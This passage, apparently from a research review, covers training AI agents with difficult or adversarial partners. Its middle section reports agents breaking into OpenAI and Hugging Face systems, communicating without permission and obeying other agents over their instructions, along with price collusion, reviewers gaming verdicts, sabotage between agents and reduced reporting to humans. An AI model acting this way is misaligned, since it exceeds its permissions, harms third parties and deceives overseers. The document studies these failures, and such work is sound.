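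The difference also appeared in a test with people. Suh and colleagues asked 283 participants to work on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the human-data user won 58.1% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained with the role-player won 50.6%, no better than chance. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the assistants in a separate benchmark. The simulated users differed in style and predictability as well as helpfulness, so excessive cooperation may explain only part of the result.

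A separate experiment comes closer to isolating uncooperative behaviour. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, trained small models on recorded conversations in which an agent successfully made travel and restaurant bookings. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning. One version of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learned only from conversations with cooperative users. Another also learned from users who showed four kinds of difficult behaviour, in equal proportions. The table shows how often each completed its bookings correctly:

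| Simulated user in the test | Trained on cooperative users only | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Drifts off topic | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Writes incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

Training with difficult users improved agents' success with every kind of difficult user tested and did not reduce it with cooperative ones. The largest gain came with users who asked for unavailable services. Agents trained only on cooperative users had never needed to refuse a request, and they tended to look up the same documentation repeatedly. They had still learned a good deal that carried over to difficult users, since small models without this training mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time. Shim and colleagues tested the same four kinds of behaviour that they used in the mixed training,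 so the results don't show how either group of agents would handle new kinds of difficult users.

Two other studies tested agents with users they had not met in training. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes varied instructions for simulated users, such as to give only one requested detail at a time. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Gemma model on equal amounts of data, one with only standard simulated users and the other with varied users as well. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the copy trained with varied users completed 36.4% of tasks and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 29.5% and 18.6% for the other copy. If each copy had about 120 chats, chance could easily explain the difference in task completion, and the difference in unwanted actions is of borderline statistical significance.

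Phan and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning in eight environments, with either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator playing the user. Their simulator had learned 13 realistic behaviours, including changing its requirements partway through and refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with it did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar users, although all nine were also simulators.

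## When learned teamwork appears where it is not wanted

Training with cooperative partners can leave gaps in what an agent learns, but it can also teach the agent habits that persist where they are unwanted. An agent that has learned to work in a team may keep helping other agents when it should be working alone. It may even give up its own score to help them, which makes sense if the whole team shared the reward during training.

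### How a team reward can favour sacrifice

Suppose five agents each work on a separate task, and each has a 0.2 chance of success. A success is worth 1 point, so together they can expect 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 points. One of them now abandons its own task and spends its time on something useful to the others, such as trying out a method that may not work. This raises the chance of each of the other four to 0.4:

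| | Agent that could give up | Each of the other four | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five work on their own tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| One gives up and helps | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If training scores each agent on its own task, an agent that gives up loses 0.2 points and gets nothing for the 0.8 points that the others gain. If every agent receives the team's total, giving up raises its reward by 0.6 points. Using the team's average instead of the total doesn't change the best choice, because giving up also raises the average, from 0.20 to 0.32.

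More generally, let the agent's own chance be p, and suppose its help raises the chance of each of the n − 1 others by d. Under a team reward, giving up pays when

(n − 1)d > p.

With five agents and p = 0.2, d must exceed 0.05. With 1,000 agents, d only has to exceed about 0.0002, so in a large team even a slight benefit to each teammate can justify a sacrifice. The agent's reward doesn't have to weight the others' scores as heavily as its own. If its reward is its own score plus λ times the score of each teammate, giving up increases its reward in the five-agent example when 0.8λ > 0.2, or λ > 1/4.

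The gradient formula given earlier leads to the same result. Under a team reward, G is the team's return, which tends to be higher after a useful sacrifice, so training makes the sacrifice more likely. Under individual scoring, the agent that gave up has a return of zero, and training makes its choice less likely. This is true even if all five agents share the same parameters. The higher returns of the four successful agents reinforce what those four did, such as using the help, but not the fifth agent's decision to give up.

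Individually scored agents could still learn to take turns if they worked together repeatedly. Over five rounds, an agent that gives up once and receives help four times expects 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 if nobody helps. But an agent that never takes its turn to give up expects 1.8, so the arrangement lasts only if the others stop helping agents that skip their turn, as reciprocators do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

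An agent that already has no chance of scoring loses nothing by helping another agent, so even one that cares only about its own score has no reason to refuse. An agent's giving up its score is therefore weak evidence of learned teamwork unless it still had a chance of scoring.

### OpenAI's account of its training

Developers have good reasons to train agents in teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would do this rather than rely on written prompts that give each agent a fixed role. Agents working in parallel save time and can try several approaches at once, but they need to avoid undoing each other's work. Epoch AI expected trial and error with a lot of computing power to teach this better than hand-written rules.

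OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) has since confirmed that the company trains models this way. It describes a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that should have worked separately on cybersecurity tests collaborated without permission and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It lists four contributing patterns: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

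According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, the company's leading models learn to work together through a collaboration tool. A model can use the tool to start a few helper agents, give them parts of its task and exchange information with them. OpenAI enables the tool for only a fraction of its training samples and intends agents to stay isolated in most training and testing.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning of agents from past training runs. In rare cases, agents without the tool had found ways to collaborate. OpenAI believes that this behaviour generalised from training with the tool, where collaboration is beneficial, and that later training reinforced it. The evidence comes from these records, not from an experiment that trained a model without the tool.

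OpenAI's explanation is plausible given the earlier argument about situations that training leaves out. As long as the tool is the only way to reach other agents, an agent that collaborates only through the tool earns the same reward as one that collaborates whenever it can, so training favours neither. Once some agents find another way to collaborate, those that collaborate whenever they can may earn more, and training then favours the unwanted behaviour.

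OpenAI also measured how unauthorised communication changed during one of the training runs for the model that drove the incident. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this rise. Serious cases may have risen because shared answers raised an agent's score and harmless messages did not, so training reinforced only the sharing. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

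### Rival explanations for the sacrifices

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. Each agent in the test had its own task and score, so even a successful sacrifice did not raise its score. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out the investigation.

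A team reward in earlier training could explain this. An agent that learned to sacrifice its own score when it was rewarded for the team's total might keep doing so when it no longer is, because training reinforces behaviour without ensuring that the agent checks how its current task is scored. OpenAI's description of its collaboration training doesn't say how it rewards the agents, so its use of a team reward is a hypothesis.

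Some of the agents' behaviour fits this hypothesis. METR did not notice agents free-riding on others' work, though individually scored agents would have had reason to, and it found very few explicit trades of favours. Agents often shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. One agent that could still pass prepared an experiment to help the others, then called it off because it judged the risk to its own score too great. Weighing the others' benefit against its own risk is much as the inequality above predicts.

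The agents may instead have been following instructions they found in their surroundings. A helper mostly has to do what the lead agent asks, and it doesn't need to understand how its part serves the whole. If it treats requests from unfamiliar agents the same way, it may sacrifice its score simply because another agent told it to. METR found that agents recruited others for risky experiments and sometimes put heavy pressure on reluctant ones. One recruited agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

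Obedience cannot explain everything, though. The first agents to try one kind of risky experiment did so before anyone was recruiting volunteers, and some described what they were doing as altruistic. Other agents refused to join the collective at all. The obedience explanation also overlaps with team reward, because a developer might train helpers on the success of the lead agent's whole task, which is a team reward even if the helpers learn only to follow orders.

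Persistence on impossible tasks is the third candidate. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. On average, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the collaboration.

An agent with an impossible task has almost nothing to give up. METR found that many of the agents in risky experiments believed they had already lost their score or were close to the end of their budget. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Persistence explains why such agents looked for help and why they had so little to lose by helping, but not why they helped instead of stopping. Some may have hoped to benefit, since many of the joint projects were attempts to find a way for everyone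 to pass, but an agent whose run ended with its sacrifice could not have benefited.

METR also had AI models classify why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, allowing several reasons for each agent. The models labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 as influenced by another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help others or the group. The researchers did not check these labels closely, and the labels cover why agents joined the attack, not why they might give up a score. They do suggest that most agents had their own success in mind, at least at first.

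A case from outside OpenAI makes it less likely that unwanted collaboration depends on OpenAI's training. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with models from several developers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent offered to collaborate with agents in separate runs, and later agents used what it had left for them. Some agents wrongly believed they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it, but others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Near-impossible tasks therefore don't fully explain what happened. The case is weak evidence about sacrifice, however, because AISI does not describe any agent giving up its own score.

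### What would separate them

The three explanations can all be partly right, but they predict sacrifices under different conditions:

| Explanation | An agent should give up its score when |
|---|---|
| Team reward | The others' expected gain exceeds its own loss, even if nobody asks |
| Following instructions | Another agent tells it to, even if the others gain little |
| Persistence | Its own chance is close to zero and helping might still lead to a pass |

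Neither OpenAI nor METR reports an experiment that separates them, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A direct test would start from copies of one model. Some would train on their own scores, some on a team total, and some as helpers rewarded only for carrying out a lead agent's requests. All would then face individually scored tasks in which the researchers varied the agent's own chance of success, the benefit to others and whether another agent asked for help.

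The nearest published work openly trains language models on a team reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) put one lead agent in charge of up to eight specialists, all copies of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained every agent on the team's result, without trying to work out what each had contributed. This simplifies training, because dividing the credit is the hard part of most multi-agent methods. They note that the developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, avoided having to divide the credit by freezing the helpers and training only the lead.

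Agents trained with the team reward learned useful teamwork. Their average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse in the same kind of team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. As training went on, the agents thought more about their colleagues and offered them more help, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

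In separate tests of collective action, cooperation improved unevenly, varying with the agents' incentives and with whether anything enforced cooperation. Training on a team reward evidently does not make an agent help everyone in every situation, which counts against the simplest version of the team-reward explanation.

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents dealt with wrongdoing around them. Throughout training, almost all refused to take part, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in scenarios about a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to tell a human about the problem. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered.

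The paper suggests that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but its experiments do not isolate the cause. This explanation is consistent with the decline of other unrewarded habits. The teams worked against a deadline, so an agent that stopped to write to a human would have lost time and gained nothing. If that is the reason, a team reward can make an agent less likely to report to people outside the team without making it more willing to do harm.

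### Sellers that collude

Agents can also cooperate where it is not wanted even when each is pursuing its own interests. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with groups of three to eight Claude agents selling the same product. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In such a market, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the rest.

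Suppose four sellers buy at 10, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 25 × 4 = 100 a round. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 takes all the customers and earns 399, but only until the others respond. If they match every cut, the price soon falls towards 10 and profits towards zero. Over many rounds, all four therefore do better by keeping the price high, as two reciprocators do by cooperating. The sellers' cooperation harms their customers, so this is another case in which a higher joint reward for the agents does not mean higher welfare for everyone affected.

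When the Claude agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. They colluded even though the game itself gave no team reward. Collusion may have been easier because all the agents ran on Claude models, which tend to make similar choices in similar situations. But this similarity can also hurt them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which greatly lowered their rewards.

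*PROVE* (2026) finds the same logic in a task where one agent judges another's work. The task resembles the case of the reviewer that approves everything, but here the reviewer is itself scored on whether its verdict is right. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and the work is correct with probability p. A reviewer that looks at no evidence expects 2p − 1 points if it accepts and 1 − 2p if it rejects, so accepting is the better choice whenever p exceeds 1/2.

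The model in the experiment solved 86–87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance was right most of the time. A developer could add a penalty λ for accepting faulty work, but at p = 0.87 this changes which choice is better only if 0.74 − 0.13λ < −0.74, which requires a penalty above 11 points. The penalty must grow as agents become more competent, because faulty work becomes rarer. The agents in *PROVE* learned blind acceptance from feedback during the task, through their private notes. *PROVE* concludes that such collusion "is not a malfunction of the model".

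### Conflicting tasks in one codebase

Another of Anthropic's August experiments gave agents tasks that could not all succeed. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each saw its work disappear as another agent replaced it. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own.

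Over four hours, some conflicts ended when one agent won by force, locking the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents realised their instructions conflicted, agreed on a truce and often asked a human to step in. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all.

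Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly earlier. In some runs, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview locked out their rivals, then reversed the lockouts and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

Some of the truces were questionable. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent writing in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers conceded, abandoning their users' instructions under a rule that no user had approved. They too gave up their own goals for the sake of a group, although here the alternative was an endless fight. Asking a human to decide would have kept the choice with the people whose instructions conflicted.

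The same family of models thus colluded when the agents could all gain and fought when only one could succeed. Anthropic does not report whether it had trained these models to work together, so neither result can be traced to team training. Other tests in the same series suggest that capable models do not automatically work well together. When groups of agents built a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. OpenAI's agents seem to have sought each other out more readily, but they were different models working on different tasks, so the contrast is only weak evidence that training made the difference.

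Three months later, Anthropic described a far larger team that did work well together. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Prompts told one lead agent to divide up the work and the 999 helpers to expect assignments. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, while automated checks reviewed their actions.

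The description of how the team worked covers tools, prompts, roles and the database. It does not mention training the agents to collaborate, but that doesn't rule out such training. In Anthropic's first attempts at the proof, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform built for shared mathematical work solved the problem. An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 then succeeded with general-purpose tools instead. The newer model may have learned to collaborate better during training, or it may have been more capable in general. The later agents also started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, so the two attempts are not directly comparable.

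## Training against harder partners

Better tools and prompts can help agents that already work well together, but an agent usually has to practise with difficult partners before it can handle them. A developer can give the hardest partners in an existing pool more weight, or train new partners to expose the agent's weaknesses. Either way, the developer needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't just select partners no agent could succeed with.

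### Worst-case weighting

With fixed weights, training aims for the best average under those weights only. Villin and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the weights. In the notation used earlier, their problem is

max over π of [ min over w of Σⱼ wⱼ J(π, πⱼ) ].

For each policy, the adversary finds the weights that give the lowest average return, which is the worst-case return defined earlier. The developer wants the policy with the highest worst-case return.

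An adversary that sees the policy before choosing might seem better off than one that has to choose first. With a finite pool and a game of fixed length, the order makes no difference. A policy that randomises is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at the start of the episode and following it to the end. If the agent draws policy d with probability φ_d, its average return is

Σ_d Σⱼ φ_d wⱼ J(d, πⱼ).

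This is linear in the φs for fixed weights and linear in the weights for fixed φs. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the value is therefore the same whether we maximise or minimise first.

In the two-lever game with one left-puller and one right-puller in the pool, that value is 0.5. An agent that pulls each lever half the time earns 0.5 with either partner. If the adversary weights the partners equally, every policy averages 0.5, so none can earn more than that with both partners. Training with fixed equal weights would therefore not favor the half-and-half policy over any other, so the adversary has to keep adjusting the weights in response to the agent.

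Villin and colleagues do this with gradient descent-ascent:

1. Start with equal weights and a random policy.
2. Measure the focal agent's return with each partner.
3. Reduce each partner's weight in proportion to that return, then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Change the policy slightly to raise its average return under the weights from before step 3.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end of training, pick one of the policies from the whole run at random.

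Suppose the left-puller has 60% of the weight and the agent pulls left 70% of the time, so its returns are 0.7 with the left-puller and 0.3 with the right-puller. With a step size of 0.5, the weights fall to 0.25 each, and the adjustment raises both to 0.5. Meanwhile the agent moves to pulling left 80% of the time, because the left-puller still had the larger weight. One pass later, the right-puller has 65% of the weight, and in the pass after that the agent starts moving back towards the right lever. The policy and weights can keep shifting in response to each other, so the last policy of a run isn't necessarily a good one.

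### The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

Against the nine scripts in the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the two objectives led to very different results. The agent trained with uniform weights learned something close to cooperating until its partner defected. Always-defect can exploit such an agent only in the first round, which accounts for the agent's worst-case return of 2.00 points. The agent trained for the worst case avoided that loss by defecting heavily from the start.

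The agent mentioned earlier shows the problem of unvisited situations in reverse. It was ignorant of cooperators because its adversary had in effect shrunk the pool to one defector.

An agent can have a good worst case without that ignorance. With a pool of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, an agent could defect in the first round and, if its partner cooperated, cooperate once and then defect in the last round. Otherwise, it would keep defecting. It would earn 14, 3 and 10 points against the three partners, in that order, for an average of 9.00. Defecting every time has the same worst case of 3 points but averages only 8.33. Training for worst-case return doesn't favor the first agent, because both earn 3 points against always-defect.

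Villin and colleagues then tested their agents with 512 unfamiliar partners that resembled the nine scripts:

| Agent trained for | Average return | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst-case return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

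The self-play agent did worse than an agent choosing at random on every measure. Training for worst-case regret kept the largest regret low but produced a slightly lower average than training for the average.

The high average of the worst-case agent is harder to explain. One likely reason is that the test partners were noisy versions of the scripts, so they sometimes failed to retaliate when they should have, which made defection more profitable. If so, the result depends on the kind of noise, and it would be risky to expect the same with other unfamiliar partners. The agent's largest regret, 9.00, probably came from playing against its own copy, which Villin and colleagues include among its partners. Two constant defectors earn 3 points each, 9 fewer than the 12 each that two cooperators would earn.

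### The kitchen experiment

In the cooking game, worst-case weighting did much better. Villin and colleagues trained ten background cooks whose rewards gave different weight to the other cook's points and to penalties. They then trained focal agents on two floor plans, with three random seeds for each method. This time the adversary chose the partner in only 95% of the episodes. The other 5% used a randomly chosen partner, so that the estimated returns stayed up to date and the agent kept training with the whole pool.

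The researchers tested the agents with the training cooks, with ten new cooks from a separate run and with partners supplied by Melting Pot. This table gives average returns, with worst-case returns in brackets:

| Agent trained for | Training cooks | New cooks | Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 209.7 (96.8) | 151.4 (33.6) | 171.8 (106.3) |
| Worst-case return | 266.9 (225.3) | 195.7 (66.0) | 273.8 (224.9) |
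| Worst-case regret | 232.0 (144.3) | 172.2 (65.1) | 206.8 (148.7) |
| Self-play | 124.8 (15.7) | 117.4 (6.7) | 101.2 (29.0) |

When paired with the training cooks, the agent trained for the worst case had a higher average score than the uniformly trained agent, whose objective was the average. This could not happen if uniform training had found the best policy for its objective, so it must have stopped well short of that policy. In one kitchen, the uniformly trained agent still scored close to zero with at least one partner.

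Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights acted as a curriculum, shifting training to new partners as the agent improved. If so, the experiment is good evidence that worst-case weighting speeds up learning within 40 million steps, but weaker evidence that it is the better objective. Training longer with uniform weights might close some of the gap.

### How far the guarantee reaches

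If training finds the solution, the method guarantees the best possible worst-case performance with the partners in the pool. Villin and colleagues extend this guarantee to partners similar to those in the pool. They define the distance between two partners as the sum of the differences between their action probabilities in the state where those probabilities differ most. For example, a partner that defects a quarter of the time is at distance 0.5 from one that always cooperates, because their probabilities of cooperating and of defecting each differ by 0.25.

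If every new partner lies within distance ε of someone in the pool, the agent's worst-case return drops by at most

εT²r/2,

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward available in one step. The number of steps enters as a square because a small difference in behaviour changes the current reward and also the situations that follow.

This bound is very loose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and r was 5, so the bound allowed a drop of 11.25 points. The worst-case agent was guaranteed 3.00 points with its training partners, so a drop that large would leave a guarantee of −8.25 in a game where no score is negative. In a 400-step kitchen where one step can earn 20 points, ε would have to be below about one in 80,000 to limit the drop to a single soup. The theorem does show that performance can't suddenly collapse with partners very close to the training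 pool, but the agent's actual performance with the 512 test partners is more informative.

### Hopeless partners

An adversary that minimises return will favour any partner in the pool with whom nobody can score. Suppose one cook blocks the serving area for the whole episode, so every team with that cook earns zero. Another cook is a novice with whom the focal agent earns 60 points, although a best response would earn 120. The adversary shifts its sampling weight to the blocker. Every episode then returns zero whatever the agent does, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

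Regret is always zero with a partner like the blocker, but it is 60 with the novice. An adversary that maximises regret therefore pairs the agent with the novice, where the agent has something to learn.

The drawback of training for regret is that it requires knowing the return a best response would get. In the kitchen task, Villin and colleagues estimated this by training a separate agent for each partner for 10 million steps. They suspect that these estimates were too rough, which would help explain why training for regret did worse than training for return.

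Selecting partners by regret can also fail, as Wang and colleagues describe, because some regret cannot be removed. In the two-object task, for example, the agent must guess what its partner will take. An adversary that seeks the largest regret may keep choosing partners of this kind after the agent has learned all it can from them.

### Why an adversary ruins a shared task

Reweighting can only use partners already in the pool. To find weaknesses that the pool doesn't expose, a developer can train new partners to lower the focal agent's score. This works well in zero-sum games, where the partner wins by lowering that score. In a shared-goal task, the partner loses whatever the focal agent loses, and its surest way to lower the score is to ruin the task for both.

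Measuring partners by regret does not solve this on its own. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which both players receive the number in the cell:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Focal agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the focal agent does, so regret is zero. If the partner plays Y and the focal agent plays A with probability p, regret is 1 − p. A partner trained to maximise regret therefore plays Y unless p is already 1. The focal agent may learn to play A, but A gains the team a point only when the partner plays Y, which earns the team at least four points less than X.

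### ROTATE

The ROTATE method of Wang and colleagues pays the partner for competence as well as for regret. Let Cⱼ be what a best response earns with partner j. In the simpler version of the method, the partner maximises

Rⱼ(π) + λCⱼ,

where λ sets the value of competence. In the game above, playing X scores 5λ and playing Y scores 1 − p + λ. Any λ above 1/4 makes X the better choice for the partner, whatever the focal agent does.

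A short theorem generalises this. Let M be the highest return that any partner could earn with its best response, and let m be the lowest return that any partner could inflict on the current focal agent. A partner that maximises the objective satisfies

Cⱼ ≥ (λM + m)/(λ + 1).

The proof starts with the most competent partner possible, which scores at least λM because regret is never negative. The maximising partner must score at least as much. Its regret is Cⱼ minus what the focal agent earns with it, so its regret is at most Cⱼ − m. Therefore (1 + λ)Cⱼ − m ≥ λM, which rearranges to the result. If M is 200 points and m is zero, λ = 1 guarantees that some cook can earn at least 100 with the maximising partner, and λ = 3 raises that to 150.

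This guarantee applies only from the start of the episode. It does not rule out the handshakes described earlier, because a partner can ruin the kitchen when paired with the focal agent without lowering the competence score it earns when paired with its own best response.

The full method therefore also measures regret and competence from the middle of episodes. The partner plays with the focal agent for a random number of steps, and then the best response takes the focal agent's place. If the partner has made the situation hopeless, the best response earns little and the partner's score falls. The method also makes the opposite swap, which gives the partner a reason to challenge the focal agent in situations the partner normally reaches only with its best response.

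A second theorem gives a similar bound for this version, averaged over the situations that the partner visits with either agent. Because the bound is an average, the partner may still be incompetent in some of those situations.

Training alternates between two phases. The program first freezes the focal agent and trains a new partner, along with that partner's best response. It then adds the partner to a buffer of all earlier partners and trains the focal agent with partners drawn uniformly from the buffer. Wang and colleagues chose uniform sampling because the partner generator already targets the agent's weaknesses. If the sampling targeted them too, the agent might forget how to play with earlier partners or cycle through the same strategies.

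They compared ROTATE with six other methods on a food-gathering game and the five standard kitchens, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar test partners for each. The worst-case columns show how much of the best achievable return the agent earned with its worst partner:

| Task | ROTATE, average | Best other method, average | ROTATE, worst case | Best other method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gathering (% collected) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 79% | 78% |
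| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 34% | 28% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 56% | 64% |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 42% | 33% |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 47% | 43% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 | 39% | 38% |

ROTATE came first in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can manage alone. Its leads were mostly small, and in every kitchen it earned less than 60% of what a best response could earn with its worst partner. With a partner trained to imitate human players, it matched the best other method in each kitchen without clearly beating it. Its main advantage there was consistency, since each of its strongest rivals did badly in at least one kitchen.

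The evidence for checking competence throughout the episode is mixed. In the five-step game described earlier, partners trained with the simpler objective still chose the ruinous action 21% of the time at λ = 5, while a strong enough bound on every visited state eliminated that choice. But in the kitchens and the food-gathering game, the simpler objective closed part of the gap to the full method on four of the six tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough to reduce sabotage in those tasks.

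The theorems also assume that the partner maximises its objective exactly, which real training runs don't achieve. In one pool of 30 partners for the food-gathering game, two ended up doing nothing. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every round trains a new partner and a new best response from scratch.

### Rational Policy Gradient

Instead of an added reward, Lauffer and colleagues use a requirement that every partner be optimal with some possible teammate. Checking this for each candidate would be impractical, so their method, Rational Policy Gradient, builds the requirement into how the partner learns.

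Each partner trains with a companion called a manipulator. The partner tries only to maximize its own reward, so it has no incentive to sabotage. The manipulator tries to teach the partner habits the focal agent can't handle. In the lever game, if the focal agent always pulls left, the manipulator pulls right. The partner learns to pull right too, which exposes the focal agent's inability to coordinate with a partner that pulls right. No manipulator can teach the partner to pull the harmful third lever, because pulling it never earns reward.

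The manipulator chooses its behaviour by calculating how a change in its play would alter the partner's next few learning steps, and how the altered partner would then affect the focal agent. Agents trained with LOLA, described earlier, influence other learners in much the same way. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

A partner that has played only with its manipulator might play badly with the focal agent merely because the situation is unfamiliar. The researchers therefore let the partner practise briefly with the agents it will meet later, and it again tries to earn a high reward.

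In the Cramped Room kitchen, the method exposed a weakness in a self-play agent, which earned 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the new partner. The agent expected both cooks to circulate clockwise, but the partner went anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to move. The partner's habit was reasonable and the agent could learn to deal with it, whereas an ordinary adversary would have blocked the kitchen without teaching the agent anything.

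Lauffer and colleagues also applied the rationality requirement to diversity methods that look for partners who do well with themselves but badly with each other. Without it, two existing methods produced cooks who earned 220 and 240 points in self-play but about 2 or less in cross-play. The cross-play scores were low because the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop unfamiliar partners from finishing a dish, not because their conventions were incompatible. With the requirement, the self-play and cross-play scores were both 240.

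The paper interprets this as a sign that Cramped Room has very little real diversity. Given the collision between clockwise and anticlockwise cooks, it could also mean that different conventions exist but the new agents had learned to adapt to them. It is also unclear how much damage sabotage does in practice. CoMeDi, one of the two methods that produced the blocking cooks, was the strongest alternative to ROTATE in Wang and colleagues' tests in the same kitchen.

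Practice with rational adversaries made agents harder to attack. In a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour, without seeing where the other is, a self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against a partner that maximised its regret. An agent trained against such partners scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 under attack. This training takes more computation, because the manipulator has to calculate gradients through the partner's learning steps. The experiments used small games and trained partners, so they don't show how well the agents would work with people.

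### GOAT

Another way to prevent sabotage is to limit what a partner can do. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) present GOAT, a method that first trains a model to imitate cooperative play and then lets an adversary search for difficult partners among those the model can generate.

The model learns from 100,000 recorded games between simulated cooks. One part compresses a cook's behaviour into a short list of numbers, and another turns such a list back into a cook that chooses actions. Changing the numbers gives a different cook, including blends that never appeared in the recordings. Training then repeats four steps:

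1. The adversary picks a list of numbers, and the model turns it into a partner.
2. The partner plays one game with its own copy and one with the focal agent.
3. The adversary learns to pick partners for which the first score exceeds the second by as much as possible.
4. The focal agent learns to do better with the partner it has just met.

The model stays frozen throughout, so the adversary can only choose among the cooks that the model is able to imitate. It cannot teach them new behaviour, such as recognising strangers and blocking their way.

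As intended, the adversary concentrated on one kind of partner for a while, then shifted to another, presumably because the focal agent had learned to work with the first. An adversary that minimised the team's return instead mostly stayed in one region, where it found partners such as a cook who stands still in a corner. The agent trained that way scored lower. This is the hopeless-partner problem again, since a model trained on cooperative games can still produce useless cooks. The frozen model prevents the adversary from inventing sabotage, but the agent also needs the regret objective.

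GOAT estimates regret by comparing how well the focal agent does with a partner to how well the partner's own copy does. This takes less compute than the proper comparison, which is with a best response to the partner, but it is less accurate. In the two-object task, a partner that always takes the first object fails with its own copy but succeeds with anyone who takes the second. GOAT's estimate would show nothing to learn from this partner. The method will tend to miss partners who do well only with someone who plays differently, such as cooks who specialise in one job.

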